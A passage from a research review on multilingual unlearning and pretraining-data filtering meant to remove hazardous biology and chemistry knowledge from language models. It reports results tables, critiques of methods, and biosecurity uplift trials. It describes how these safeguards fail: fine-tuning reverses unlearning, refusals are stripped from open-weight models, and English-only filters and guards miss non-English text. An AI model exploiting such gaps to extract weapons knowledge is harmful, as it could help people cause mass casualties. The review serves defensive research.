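| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
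| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.59 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.029 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| FLAT, which trains only on the forget set | 0.61 | 0.084 | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.257 | 0.51 | 0.197 |

UNLEARN was the only method to pass the threshold in Spanish, and the same was true for Mixtral and Aya 23, two other multilingual models. But the researchers developed UNLEARN themselves and have filed a patent application on it, and some of their figures for competing methods look odd. Gradient ascent with a retain term left English almost intact but destroyed the model's Spanish, although the forget set was in English. In the ten-language experiments described earlier, unlearning in English usually did less damage in distant languages than in English. Mixtral and Aya 23 also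 have almost identical Spanish results for gradient ascent, with a utility of 0.059 and p-values of 8.92 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 8.94 × 10⁻¹⁹. Two different models are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the tables may contain an error and an independent replication would help.

UNLEARN worked less well across scripts. After unlearning in English, Llama 3's forget quality was 0.249 in Italian but 0.040 in Hindi, below the threshold. For Hindi in Latin letters it was 0.174. Aya 23 showed the same gap in Chinese, with 0.046 in Chinese characters and 0.153 in Latin letters. When Llama 3 unlearned in Hindi instead, its forget quality in English was only 0.002.

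Unlearning in English also damaged Aya 23 more in Hindi and Chinese than in English. Its utility fell from 0.55 to 0.50 in English, from 0.39 to 0.26 in Hindi and from 0.27 to 0.15 in Chinese. In Chinese, the model lost nearly half its utility and still didn't pass the test of forgetting.

Unlearning in every language variant except the one being tested raised Llama 4's forget quality in Hindi to 0.123, compared with 0.085 after unlearning in English alone. The researchers say this method beat unlearning in any one other language in every case, but in Aya 23 it gave 0.165 in Spanish, against 0.248 from English alone. The Hindi result is also weak evidence of how the method would perform in a language left out entirely, because the forget set apparently included the same Hindi text in Latin letters.

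### Choosing which layers to change

Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning applied to a whole model changes the later layers most. MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) instead changes only one middle layer, where representations depend least on language. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) choose that layer using two measures.

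The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether a layer arranges the same questions in the same way in two languages. The researchers run a set of questions through the model in English and record the layer's hidden state for each one. They then make a table, K, of how similar each question's state is to every other's. A second table, L, does the same for the Spanish translations. CKA compares the tables:

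CKA = HSIC(K, L) ÷ √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when the high values in the two tables fall in the same places. If English questions about acids resemble one another but do not resemble English questions about gases, and the same holds in Spanish, CKA will be close to 1. The researchers average CKA over all pairs of languages.

The second measure, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), shows how much the layer groups text by language:

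LRDS = average similarity of different questions in the same language − average similarity of different questions in different languages

If the averages are 0.800 and 0.795, LRDS is 0.005, which means the language of a question makes almost no difference. A layer qualifies if its CKA is above the model's average and its LRDS is no more than a chosen multiple of the lowest LRDS of any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, layers 8 to 23 qualified. The multiple was 2.5 for this model, 4.4 for BLOOM and 1.5 for Qwen 2.5. The researchers recommend choosing it by looking at a plot, so the selection isn't fully automatic.

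The MUTE experiments used 203 high-school chemistry questions as the forget set, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law questions as the retain set. The models were first fine-tuned on both sets in every language tested. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set, was then applied to one layer at a time using English, Spanish and Portuguese text. German, French, Hindi and Italian were held out. The table averages the scores for Llama 3.1.

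| Layer changed | Chemistry, held-out languages | History and law, held-out languages | History and law, languages used in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 51.5% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 31.8% | 61.7% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 49.8% | 67.3% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 51.5% | 69.3% |

Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but ruined the model's performance in the held-out languages, which the researchers attribute to early layers holding basic language processing. The retain set probably contributed too, because it covered only English, Spanish and Portuguese and left the other languages unprotected during training. Adding history and law questions in more languages would be an easy fix, since they are safe to translate. Changing layer 30 did nothing, apparently because the model had already retrieved the answer by then. Changing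 layers 9 and 16 caused forgetting across many languages with little other damage, and starting from German, French and Italian instead worked about as well.

The other results support the general idea better than they support the method of choosing a layer. In Qwen 2.5, the measures pointed to layer 19, where unlearning cut average chemistry accuracy from 42.6 to 15.8 percent. Unlearning at layer 12, outside the region the measures indicated, cut it to 1.6 percent and left history and law accuracy at 11.7 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for layer 19. The effect of depth also depends on the algorithm, and early layers do not always cause a collapse. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, changing an early layer of Llama 3.1 left history and law accuracy at 55.3 percent, close to the 59.1 percent before unlearning. With SLUG, which makes one large update to a single layer, accuracy on both chemistry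 and history and law fell to zero at layer 9. At layer 20, the model kept 35.4 percent of the chemistry answers and only 31.4 percent of the history and law ones.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu also claim that MUTE erases the chemistry rather than suppressing it. Their evidence comes from Logit Lens, a technique that converts a hidden state from the middle of the model directly into probabilities for the next token. For English chemistry questions, the probability of the right answer was 23.0 percent in the original model, 29.4 percent after fine-tuning and 1.5 percent after the change to layer 9. But a model that had never learned the answers should look like the original, at around 23 percent. The 1.5 percent figure suggests that the layer's output on chemistry questions is scrambled, which is what RMU is designed to do. The result shows that the change happens inside the model and not just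 at its output, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Training on harmless data has reversed RMU before, and the researchers did not test relearning.

### Wide forgetting and damage to other abilities

The same paper shows the trade-off most clearly. Its comparison runs applied gradient ascent to all layers of Llama 3.1, using English, Spanish and Portuguese. At a low learning rate, average accuracy across seven languages fell only from 75 to 56 percent on chemistry, and accuracy on history and law did not fall. At five times that rate, chemistry fell to 1 percent, but history and law fell from 59 to 20 percent. MUTE also reached 1 percent on chemistry but kept 55 percent on history and law. The comparison is a little unfair to gradient ascent, because the runs included no learning rate between these two, and MUTE differed in its algorithm as well as its choice of layer.

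Bronec and Helcl (2026) argue in *Thesis Proposal* that every current method that unlearns a measurable share of its target also significantly degrades the model. They also warn that multilingual studies are hard to compare because their data and measures differ so much. The table below therefore lists what each study tested without ranking the studies.

| | Forgetting in held-out languages | Cost to other abilities | Languages needed in the forget set | Material |
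|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint unlearning, Choi and colleagues | Not tested | Small on other sentences and facts | Every target language | Ordinary sentences and general facts |
| Shared subspace, Lizzo and Heck | From English: passed in Spanish and Italian, failed in Hindi and Chinese script | Small in English; in Chinese, nearly half in Aya 23 and almost nine tenths in Mixtral | One for the main test, all of them to find the shared part | Invented authors |
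| Middle layers, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu | Nearly complete in Llama 3.1, partial in Qwen 2.5 | A few points on history and law | Three | High-school chemistry added by fine-tuning |

MUTE has the best result on held-out languages and needs the forget set in only three languages, but its models had just learned the chemistry questions in every language through a short fine-tuning run. Dangerous knowledge from pretraining is likely to be harder to remove. The retain test covered history and law but not other chemistry or biology. With WMDP in English, unlearning did damage a nearby subject, removing most of a model's knowledge of introductory virology.

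None of the three approaches has a published result on WMDP or other hazardous material in several languages. Bronec and Helcl suggest that refusal training may suit such material better than unlearning, because a model can work out dangerous details from general biology and chemistry, and removing those subjects would make it much less useful. Refusal training would help with a hosted model, but anyone who strips the refusals out of an open-weight model could still get the knowledge.

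The tests also cover few languages, 12 at most. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark in 174 languages and a method designed to account for language coverage.

### Whether they agree on where a fact is stored

Lizzo and Heck, and Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, both conclude that languages share much of what a model knows, with some parts specific to each language. Lizzo and Heck locate the shared knowledge in a set of directions in every layer, while Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu's work on MUTE places it in one region in the middle of the model. Both could be right if the shared directions matter most in the middle layers, which a researcher could test by removing them one layer at a time. Choi and colleagues don't propose a location, but they found that unlearning in English barely affected other languages, which fits better with each language storing its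 own copy of a fact. So does the finding that planted facts hardly transferred between English and Arabic.

Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Models trained on the same questions in many languages during one short run may store them together, but models may not do so when a fact appears in different languages in unrelated documents, far apart in the training data.

Successful unlearning is also weak evidence of where a model stores a fact, because changing a layer can block the answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. In Llama 3.1, changing layer 2, 4, 9 or 16 was enough to stop the chemistry answers, but at most one of those layers could be the only place the chemistry is stored. A stronger test would be to copy the middle layers' activations from a model that knows a fact into one that never learned it, and check whether the answer then appears in every language.

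## Training-data filters built for English

Filtering largely avoids the question of whether a fact is erased or only suppressed, because the model never trains on the documents that contain it. Its weak point is recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches. The filter described in most detail, from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), was built from English text.

### How the filter chooses documents

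WMDP, the proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge, comes with two collections of biology papers, one with 24,453 papers on the risky subjects and one with 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues drew their word list from the risky collection. In their main text they report using all 24,453 papers, but in an appendix they report using 15,231, after setting others aside for testing.

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to list the scientific terms in each paper that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the same model classified whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. The researchers then compared the two collections and kept only the 6,178 terms for which the risky papers accounted for at least 40 percent of uses. A published sample includes "newcastle disease virus", the names of several laboratory reagents and the very broad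 "bioinformatics".

A program then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the training text. This search cleared most documents with very little computation.

Documents with two or more terms can go on to a classifier, a small model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. About a third were examples of risky biology. Because scientific papers differ from most web pages, the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added ordinary web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and gives each chunk a probability of being risky. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the program deletes the whole document, so it can delete documents that the classifier rates as very probably harmless.

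For the two models featured in their main results, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the first 500 billion tokens of training text with the word list alone. They removed every document with two listed terms, about 34.5 million documents in total. They used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens, and only for one of the two models. They also trained a model using both stages throughout, which added 0.83 percent to the computing needed for training.

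The word list flagged 98 percent of the risky papers in a held-out test set (its recall). Of the papers it flagged, 58 percent were risky (its precision), and this share fell to 44 percent when the test included web pages. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

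The 98 percent figure has a narrow basis because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on their actual training text because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from the filtered models' low biology scores that recall was high enough. The share of hazardous documents this filter caught is therefore unknown, even in English.

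### What filtering did to the models

The table shows the results for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The two biology columns use the cleaner subsets of WMDP described earlier, and random guessing would score 25 percent on both. MMLU measures general ability.

| Filter on the first 500 billion tokens | Filter on the last 50 billion tokens | Biology, choosing among four options | Biology, each answer scored separately | MMLU |
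|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance only when the researchers evaluated each answer separately. When the models saw all four options, they scored 9 to 10 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of this gap comes from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, whose effect the cleaner subset reduces but may not remove.

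The unfiltered model didn't know much biology either, because the researchers trained it only until it reached 50 percent on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is slightly larger and was trained on far more text, scores 64.6 and 46.3 percent on the two subsets. The filter therefore had only 11 points of knowledge to remove on the separately scored questions, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a more capable model.

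The filtered models held up well against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WMDP's own collection of risky papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and each attack took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models' biology scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's score, which is how O'Brien and colleagues define resistance. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, much as RMU does. A short period of fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, even when the text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all.

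They are cautious about how much this proves. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more, so they expect the real obstacle to be finding good training text. WMDP's questions and papers cost its makers more than $200,000, and real weapons material would be harder to collect.

Filtering gave almost no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented most of this improvement, though no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. That is less reassuring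 if the person can't read the document's language, and they ran this test only in English.

They also tried teaching models false biology to displace accurate knowledge. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Anthropic's experiment and a warning from protein models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score every pretraining document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. This model scored 30.8 percent on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7 percent for a model trained on unfiltered text (each ±0.4 points). Guessing scores 25 percent, so filtering removed a third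 of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

By the same calculation, the *Deep Ignorance* model that used the classifier at the end lost half of its above-chance score when it saw all four options and 84 percent when each answer was scored separately. The two studies used different models and different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much text they deleted, and a filter that deletes more will usually remove more knowledge.

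Their most useful result for judging filters is that a two-step filter failed to lower a model's score on the weapons questions. They first compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the purpose. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, following written rules, scored highest at 0.96, and a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples came second at 0.94. Running Claude over the whole training text would have cost too much, so they filtered with the smaller model first and used Claude as a second step. The model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

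Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the documents in their test. Both were presumably in English, or mostly so. If a change of style can make a classifier that scored 0.96 useless in practice, a change of language could too, and testing on English documents would not reveal the problem.

Filtering can also be less durable than it was in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested it on models trained on protein sequences rather than human language, and found that others could reverse it with fairly modest resources. The researchers therefore withheld their models and filtered data, and they recommend controls on who can get models and data. The study has no direct bearing on leakage between languages, since proteins have no equivalent of a second language, but it suggests that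 the resistance to 10,000 steps may depend on the kind of model and on how easily an attacker can get the missing data.

### A Russian document in the pipeline

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues didn't test cross-lingual leakage, because the filtered models had almost no chance to learn hazardous biology in another language and were tested only in English. The pretraining text came from DCLM, a collection of English web pages. Half of the last 50 billion training tokens also came from DCLM, and most of the rest was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice exercises. The one clear source of other languages was a set of exercises called Flan, some of which ask for a translation.

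An English-only training run removes foreign documents more bluntly, by language. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes one such pipeline, based on the one behind the open OLMo models. The pipeline keeps a document only if its estimated probability of being in English is above 0.65 and it contains at least two common English words. These checks reject Russian recipes as well as Russian virology papers. The filters therefore remove nearly all hazardous Russian documents, but only because they remove nearly everything in Russian.

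A developer who wants a model that can answer in Russian has to keep Russian text in the training data. Suppose the developer removes the language rule from the *Deep Ignorance* filter and changes nothing else. The filter then checks a Russian lecture on how viruses mutate against its word list. The list is in English and the filter looks for exact strings of letters, so the Russian word for "coronaviruses", written in Cyrillic, doesn't match.

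Some terms would still match. Russian scientists write species names in Latin, so a paper on tick-borne disease could contain "ixodes ricinus", a tick on the list. Protein codes such as "s100a8" also stay the same in many languages. Many Russian journals print an English abstract, which could contain two listed terms by itself. A formal research article therefore has a fair chance of being flagged, but a lecture transcript, school textbook or forum post is much less likely to be. The filter would work somewhat better on languages that use the Latin alphabet, though small spelling differences can prevent a match. German spells the listed term "polyomavirus" the same way, but Spanish spells it "poliomavirus".

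These are predictions based on how the list works. Translating the list, the simplest fix, would probably help only partly. The researchers chose terms by how often they appear in risky papers compared with general biology papers, and they counted this in English. A translated term may be common in ordinary Russian writing, or Russian scientists may use a different word.

It is hard to say which way the classifier would err on a Russian document that reaches it. ModernBERT was trained mostly on English text and computer code, and O'Brien and colleagues then trained it for this task on English documents only. Among the documents it seemed to have removed by mistake, they found translation exercises, including one that gave a sentence about monitoring droughts in English and then in French. They name the classifier's English-only training as a possible cause. Because the threshold is about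 1 percent, a slightly raised score on unfamiliar text would be enough to delete a document. The classifier might therefore delete too much foreign text, dangerous or not, rather than too little.

The order of the stages matters more, because the classifier reviews only what the word list passes to it, so the list sets an upper limit on recall. For example, if the list flagged a hypothetical 30 percent of the hazardous Russian documents, the complete filter could remove at most 30 percent, even with a perfect classifier. Anthropic's chosen classifier scores every document, which avoids this limit but takes more computing. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the classifier handled any language other than English.

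### What classifiers do outside English

Searches of preprints found no measurement of a hazard filter's recall in any language other than English, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from guards, which are classifiers that screen users' requests to a chatbot. Guards look for subjects such as crime, violence and self-harm, which are only a proxy for hazardous science, and they read short requests instead of long documents.

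In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) compared a guard NVIDIA trained on English examples with their own, trained on nine languages. Both started from the same multilingual model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows recall, the percentage of harmful requests each guard caught, on three public tests. A dash means the researchers reported no result for that language.

| Test | Guard trained on | English | Arabic | French | Hindi | Chinese |
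|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English | 92 | 43 | – | – | 55 |
| MultiJail | Nine languages | 96 | 89 | – | – | 93 |
| Aya Red-teaming | English | 81 | 28 | 57 | 55 | – |
| Aya Red-teaming | Nine languages | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 | – |
| XSafety | English | 70 | 14 | 20 | 13 | 24 |
| XSafety | Nine languages | 81 | 50 | 47 | 49 | 50 |

The guard trained on English missed more than half of the harmful Arabic requests on every test. Its very low scores on XSafety probably exaggerate the effect of the training language. The non-English versions of XSafety may be harder, since the guard trained on nine languages also did much worse on them than on the English version.

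The English-trained guard did not reliably work better in languages that share English's alphabet. On the Aya test, it did about as well in Hindi as in French. On the researchers' own test, its F1 score (out of 100) was 86 in English, 66 in both German and Chinese, and 50 in Japanese. The pattern is less consistent than for unlearning, where results in Latin-alphabet languages were usually closest to those in English. In Pan and Wang's test, described earlier, the classifier blocked far more questions in French than in Portuguese, though both use the Latin alphabet.

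The gap was smaller for longer text. When Joshi and colleagues had the same English-trained guard judge a chatbot's answers, it scored 87 in English and 69 to 83 in the other eight languages, compared with 50 to 69 for users' requests. Answers are closer to training documents than one-line requests are, because they give the classifier more words to go on. The table may therefore understate the recall of a filter that reads whole documents. But these guards started from a multilingual model, and a filter built on ModernBERT would start with much less knowledge of other languages.

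Training on a few more languages closed most of the gap. The English-trained guard averaged 64 on nine of the 17 languages tested. A guard trained on English and Hindi averaged 79 on requests in all 17, most of which it had not seen in this training. The average rose to 84 with four training languages and 85 with twelve. This suggests that a developer extending a hazard filter would not need labelled documents in every language the model supports.

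*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from a company that makes a guard covering 46 languages, says that the guard missed translated harmful requests much more often than English ones when trained only in English, though it gives no figures. The company first tried adding translations of only the harmful examples. The guard then learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The company solved this problem by translating harmless examples into every language too. A hazard filter trained with translations of only the harmful examples would delete many harmless Chinese pages.

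The translations went wrong in ways that would also affect hazardous science. The language models typically refused to translate 5 to 20 percent of the harmful examples in each language, and some refusals came back in the target language. One in Swahili got through an English check and ended up in the data as a harmless example. In a trial with Amharic, the model meant to check the translations rejected 29 of 30 that the company judged accurate. Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse. Models would probably refuse to translate papers on dangerous pathogens at least as often, which would leave the filter with the fewest examples of the text it most needs to catch.

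### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that by 2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned such filtering, but none had published precise details. Chen and colleagues' post, from August 2025, gives the method and the effect for one experiment, but not the share of text removed or the languages covered. It also describes research models, so it doesn't show what Anthropic does for the models it sells. An outsider therefore can't tell whether any of these companies' filters cover Russian, Arabic or Chinese.

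Open projects disclose more. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, filtered its training text for toxic language in nine languages. *Apertus* (2025) also reports how the model's abilities were affected by two other filters, one for data licences and one for exercises that overlapped with test questions. Several multilingual tests showed much the same pattern as in English. Other developers could report on a hazard filter in the same way.

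Success at filtering out toxic language doesn't predict success at filtering out hazardous science, however. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model whose makers had filtered harmful and toxic text from its pretraining data. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, and fails for tone and willingness to comply, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The Apertus filter is evidence that a developer can filter in nine languages, but it provides little evidence of how much knowledge a model would lose if the filter targeted virology.

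Because the Apertus training text is open, outsiders can search it. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) built a search index for it and looked for harmful terms in nine languages, including English, French, Thai and Kabyle. Most of the terms came from existing lists of profanity and abusive words. The researchers also searched for passages on a few chemical weapons agents and their precursors. The word counts don't show what share of the hazardous documents a filter would have caught. But the same index would let someone search the text for hazardous biology in Arabic or Thai, which outsiders can't do with a closed model's training text.

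### How a gap in recall becomes a gap in knowledge

The effect of a filter's uneven recall depends on how much the model learns in one language from text in another. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the training text contains 10,000 hazardous documents, 8,500 in English and 1,500 in Arabic. If the filter's recall is 95 percent in English and 40 percent in Arabic, 425 English documents and 900 Arabic ones get through. The 40 percent is a guess, but it is close to the English-trained guard's 43 percent in Arabic on MultiJail.

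Transfer between the languages is t, which works like CL_eq, the measure from the planted-fact experiments of how much reading a fact in another language is worth. A model's effective exposure in English is then:

exposure in English = English documents + t × Arabic documents

The formula for Arabic swaps the two languages. For t, we use 5.9 percent, the highest figure that Gaber and colleagues measured for English and Arabic in their own scripts. Exposure in English before filtering is then 8,500 + 0.059 × 1,500, or about 8,589 documents. After filtering, it is 425 + 0.059 × 900, or about 478 documents, which is 94 percent lower. The table gives the results for three levels of transfer.

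| Transfer | English, before | English, after | Fall | Arabic, before | Arabic, after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,500 | 425 | 95% | 1,500 | 900 | 40% |
| 5.9% | 8,589 | 478 | 94% | 2,002 | 925 | 54% |
| 50% | 9,250 | 875 | 91% | 5,750 | 1,113 | 81% |

At 5.9 percent transfer, the filter cuts exposure in Arabic by only about half, because most of what the model knows in Arabic comes from Arabic documents. At 50 percent transfer, the filter cuts it by 81 percent, but only because the unfiltered model would have learned so much more from English. The remaining exposure in Arabic is actually higher, at 1,113 documents compared with 925. The remaining exposure in English also nearly doubles, from 478 to 875, because the Arabic documents that the filter missed now count for more.

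The number of documents left is a better guide to what a model will learn than the percentage removed. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* reports counts instead of proportions for this reason, citing earlier research that a model's learning of a fact depends on how many times the fact occurs. The count alone can still mislead, because exposure to each fact depends on how many facts the documents cover. The accuracy curve for Gaber and colleagues' planted facts flattened out near 1,000 readings, so if all the documents in the example taught one fact, cutting the exposure in Arabic from 2,002 to 925 would make almost no difference to the model's answers. If they covered 100 facts equally, exposure to each would fall from about 20 to 9, and the model might not know them well in either case. The filter would matter most between these extremes, where the curve is steep.

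The calculation treats every document as equally informative and assumes that transfer is the same in both directions, though it wasn't in some of Gaber and colleagues' tests. It also leaves out knowledge that a model could piece together from harmless documents.

If the filter's recall in Arabic were 10 percent instead of 40, with transfer still at 5.9 percent, the reduction in exposure would shrink from 94.4 to 94.1 percent in English and from 54 to 31 percent in Arabic. A developer who tested the model only in English would probably not notice that the filter was missing 90 percent of the hazardous Arabic documents.

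## What the gap means for biological and chemical misuse

Suppose a filter does miss 90 percent of the hazardous Arabic documents in a training set. This creates a danger only if someone could use what the model learned from them to cause harm. The argument that someone could has five premises, and the conclusion needs every one of them:

1. Hazardous detail exists in text outside English, or stays in the model in a form that other languages can reach.
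2. Removing it in English leaves it in place.
3. What remains is specific enough to help someone.
4. A person can get it out, even without knowing the language, because the model can translate.
5. The developer's other safeguards don't stop that person.

Searches found no study that tests the whole chain of premises on hazardous science. Some of the premises are well supported by tests on harmless material, but others have very little support.

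### Hazardous detail outside English

How much hazardous material an English-trained filter could miss depends partly on how much science is published in other languages. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) analysed the languages of 87.6 million publications from 1990 to 2023. In Dimensions, one of its two databases, the English share of articles fell from 93.86 percent in 1990 to 85.51 percent in 2023, mainly because publishing in Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew. Dimensions listed 4,989,675 English articles in 2023, which implies about 845,000 in other languages across all subjects. Almost all papers in the natural sciences and engineering were in English, and the share was somewhat lower in biomedicine and health.

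Scientists also cite mostly English work, whatever language they write in. Of the references in the data, 98.89 percent were to English documents. A Portuguese virology paper therefore probably builds on methods that English papers also describe, so other languages are unlikely to hold a large separate body of hazardous science. But a filter trained on English text could remove an English paper and still miss a Portuguese one that restates its method.

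Pradier and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on linguistic diversity. The databases often label non-English papers as English, and their coverage of Russian, Korean and Chinese is too poor for firm conclusions. The counts also omit much of the text models are trained on, such as textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts, and they don't measure how much of the non-English text is hazardous.

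The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, states in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that relevant technical knowledge is spread across non-English literature and communities, so tests in English alone may understate what a model can produce (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The forum assumes this spread and gives no figures for it. The assumption is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much hazardous text there is in any language other than English.

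Unlearning often blocks access to a fact without erasing it. A question in another language might avoid the block, even if the model's training data never stated the fact in that language.

### What removal in English leaves behind

Experiments on harmless facts support this premise, but how much knowledge survives depends on how the model learned it. Much of the knowledge survived unlearning in English if the model had learned the facts in several languages, but little survived if it had read them only in English. Hazardous biology probably includes facts of both kinds.

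The one direct test on proxy questions about hazardous biology is evidence against leakage, as Jang and colleagues recovered almost nothing by translating WMDP questions. But the models they tested may have known little biology in those languages to begin with. Leakage should be greatest in models that learned a lot of science in several languages, and searches found no such test on those models.

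For filtering, the premise rests on how English word lists work, because searches found no measurement of a hazard filter's recall in another language.

### Whether the remaining knowledge could help anyone

A model can answer exam questions about virology without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of its kind on how much models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of the time and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from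 its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was well within chance, but too few people succeeded to rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

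Other measures favoured the models slightly. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

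These results put a rough upper limit on how much leaked knowledge could help. The models in the trial still had their biology knowledge, and their developers' safety classifiers were off. An equally capable model that kept only part of that knowledge, in another language, should help less. But the limit applies only to models from mid-2025 and to people working in English, since the trial required enough English to follow written protocols. The same model might make more difference to people working in a language with less biology on the internet.

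The ceiling has probably risen since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants with models as having requested the correct materials. But many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces with the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

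If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It still suggests that both wrong advice and a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Searches found no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

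Computer-based tests show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without models attempted four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Accuracy on written problems is also weaker evidence of danger than success in a laboratory.

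RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concludes that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, a more worrying result than the laboratory trial's. Its researchers questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. Both results can be right, because the RAND researchers assessed what the models wrote, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what beginners did with such advice.

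The risk also extends beyond novices. In *Claude Fable 5*, a report on its own tests, Anthropic judges that its model Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it ran without safeguards. Experts can recognise wrong answers and fill gaps themselves, so fragments of knowledge would be more useful to them than to beginners. But they could also probably find and read the literature without a model.

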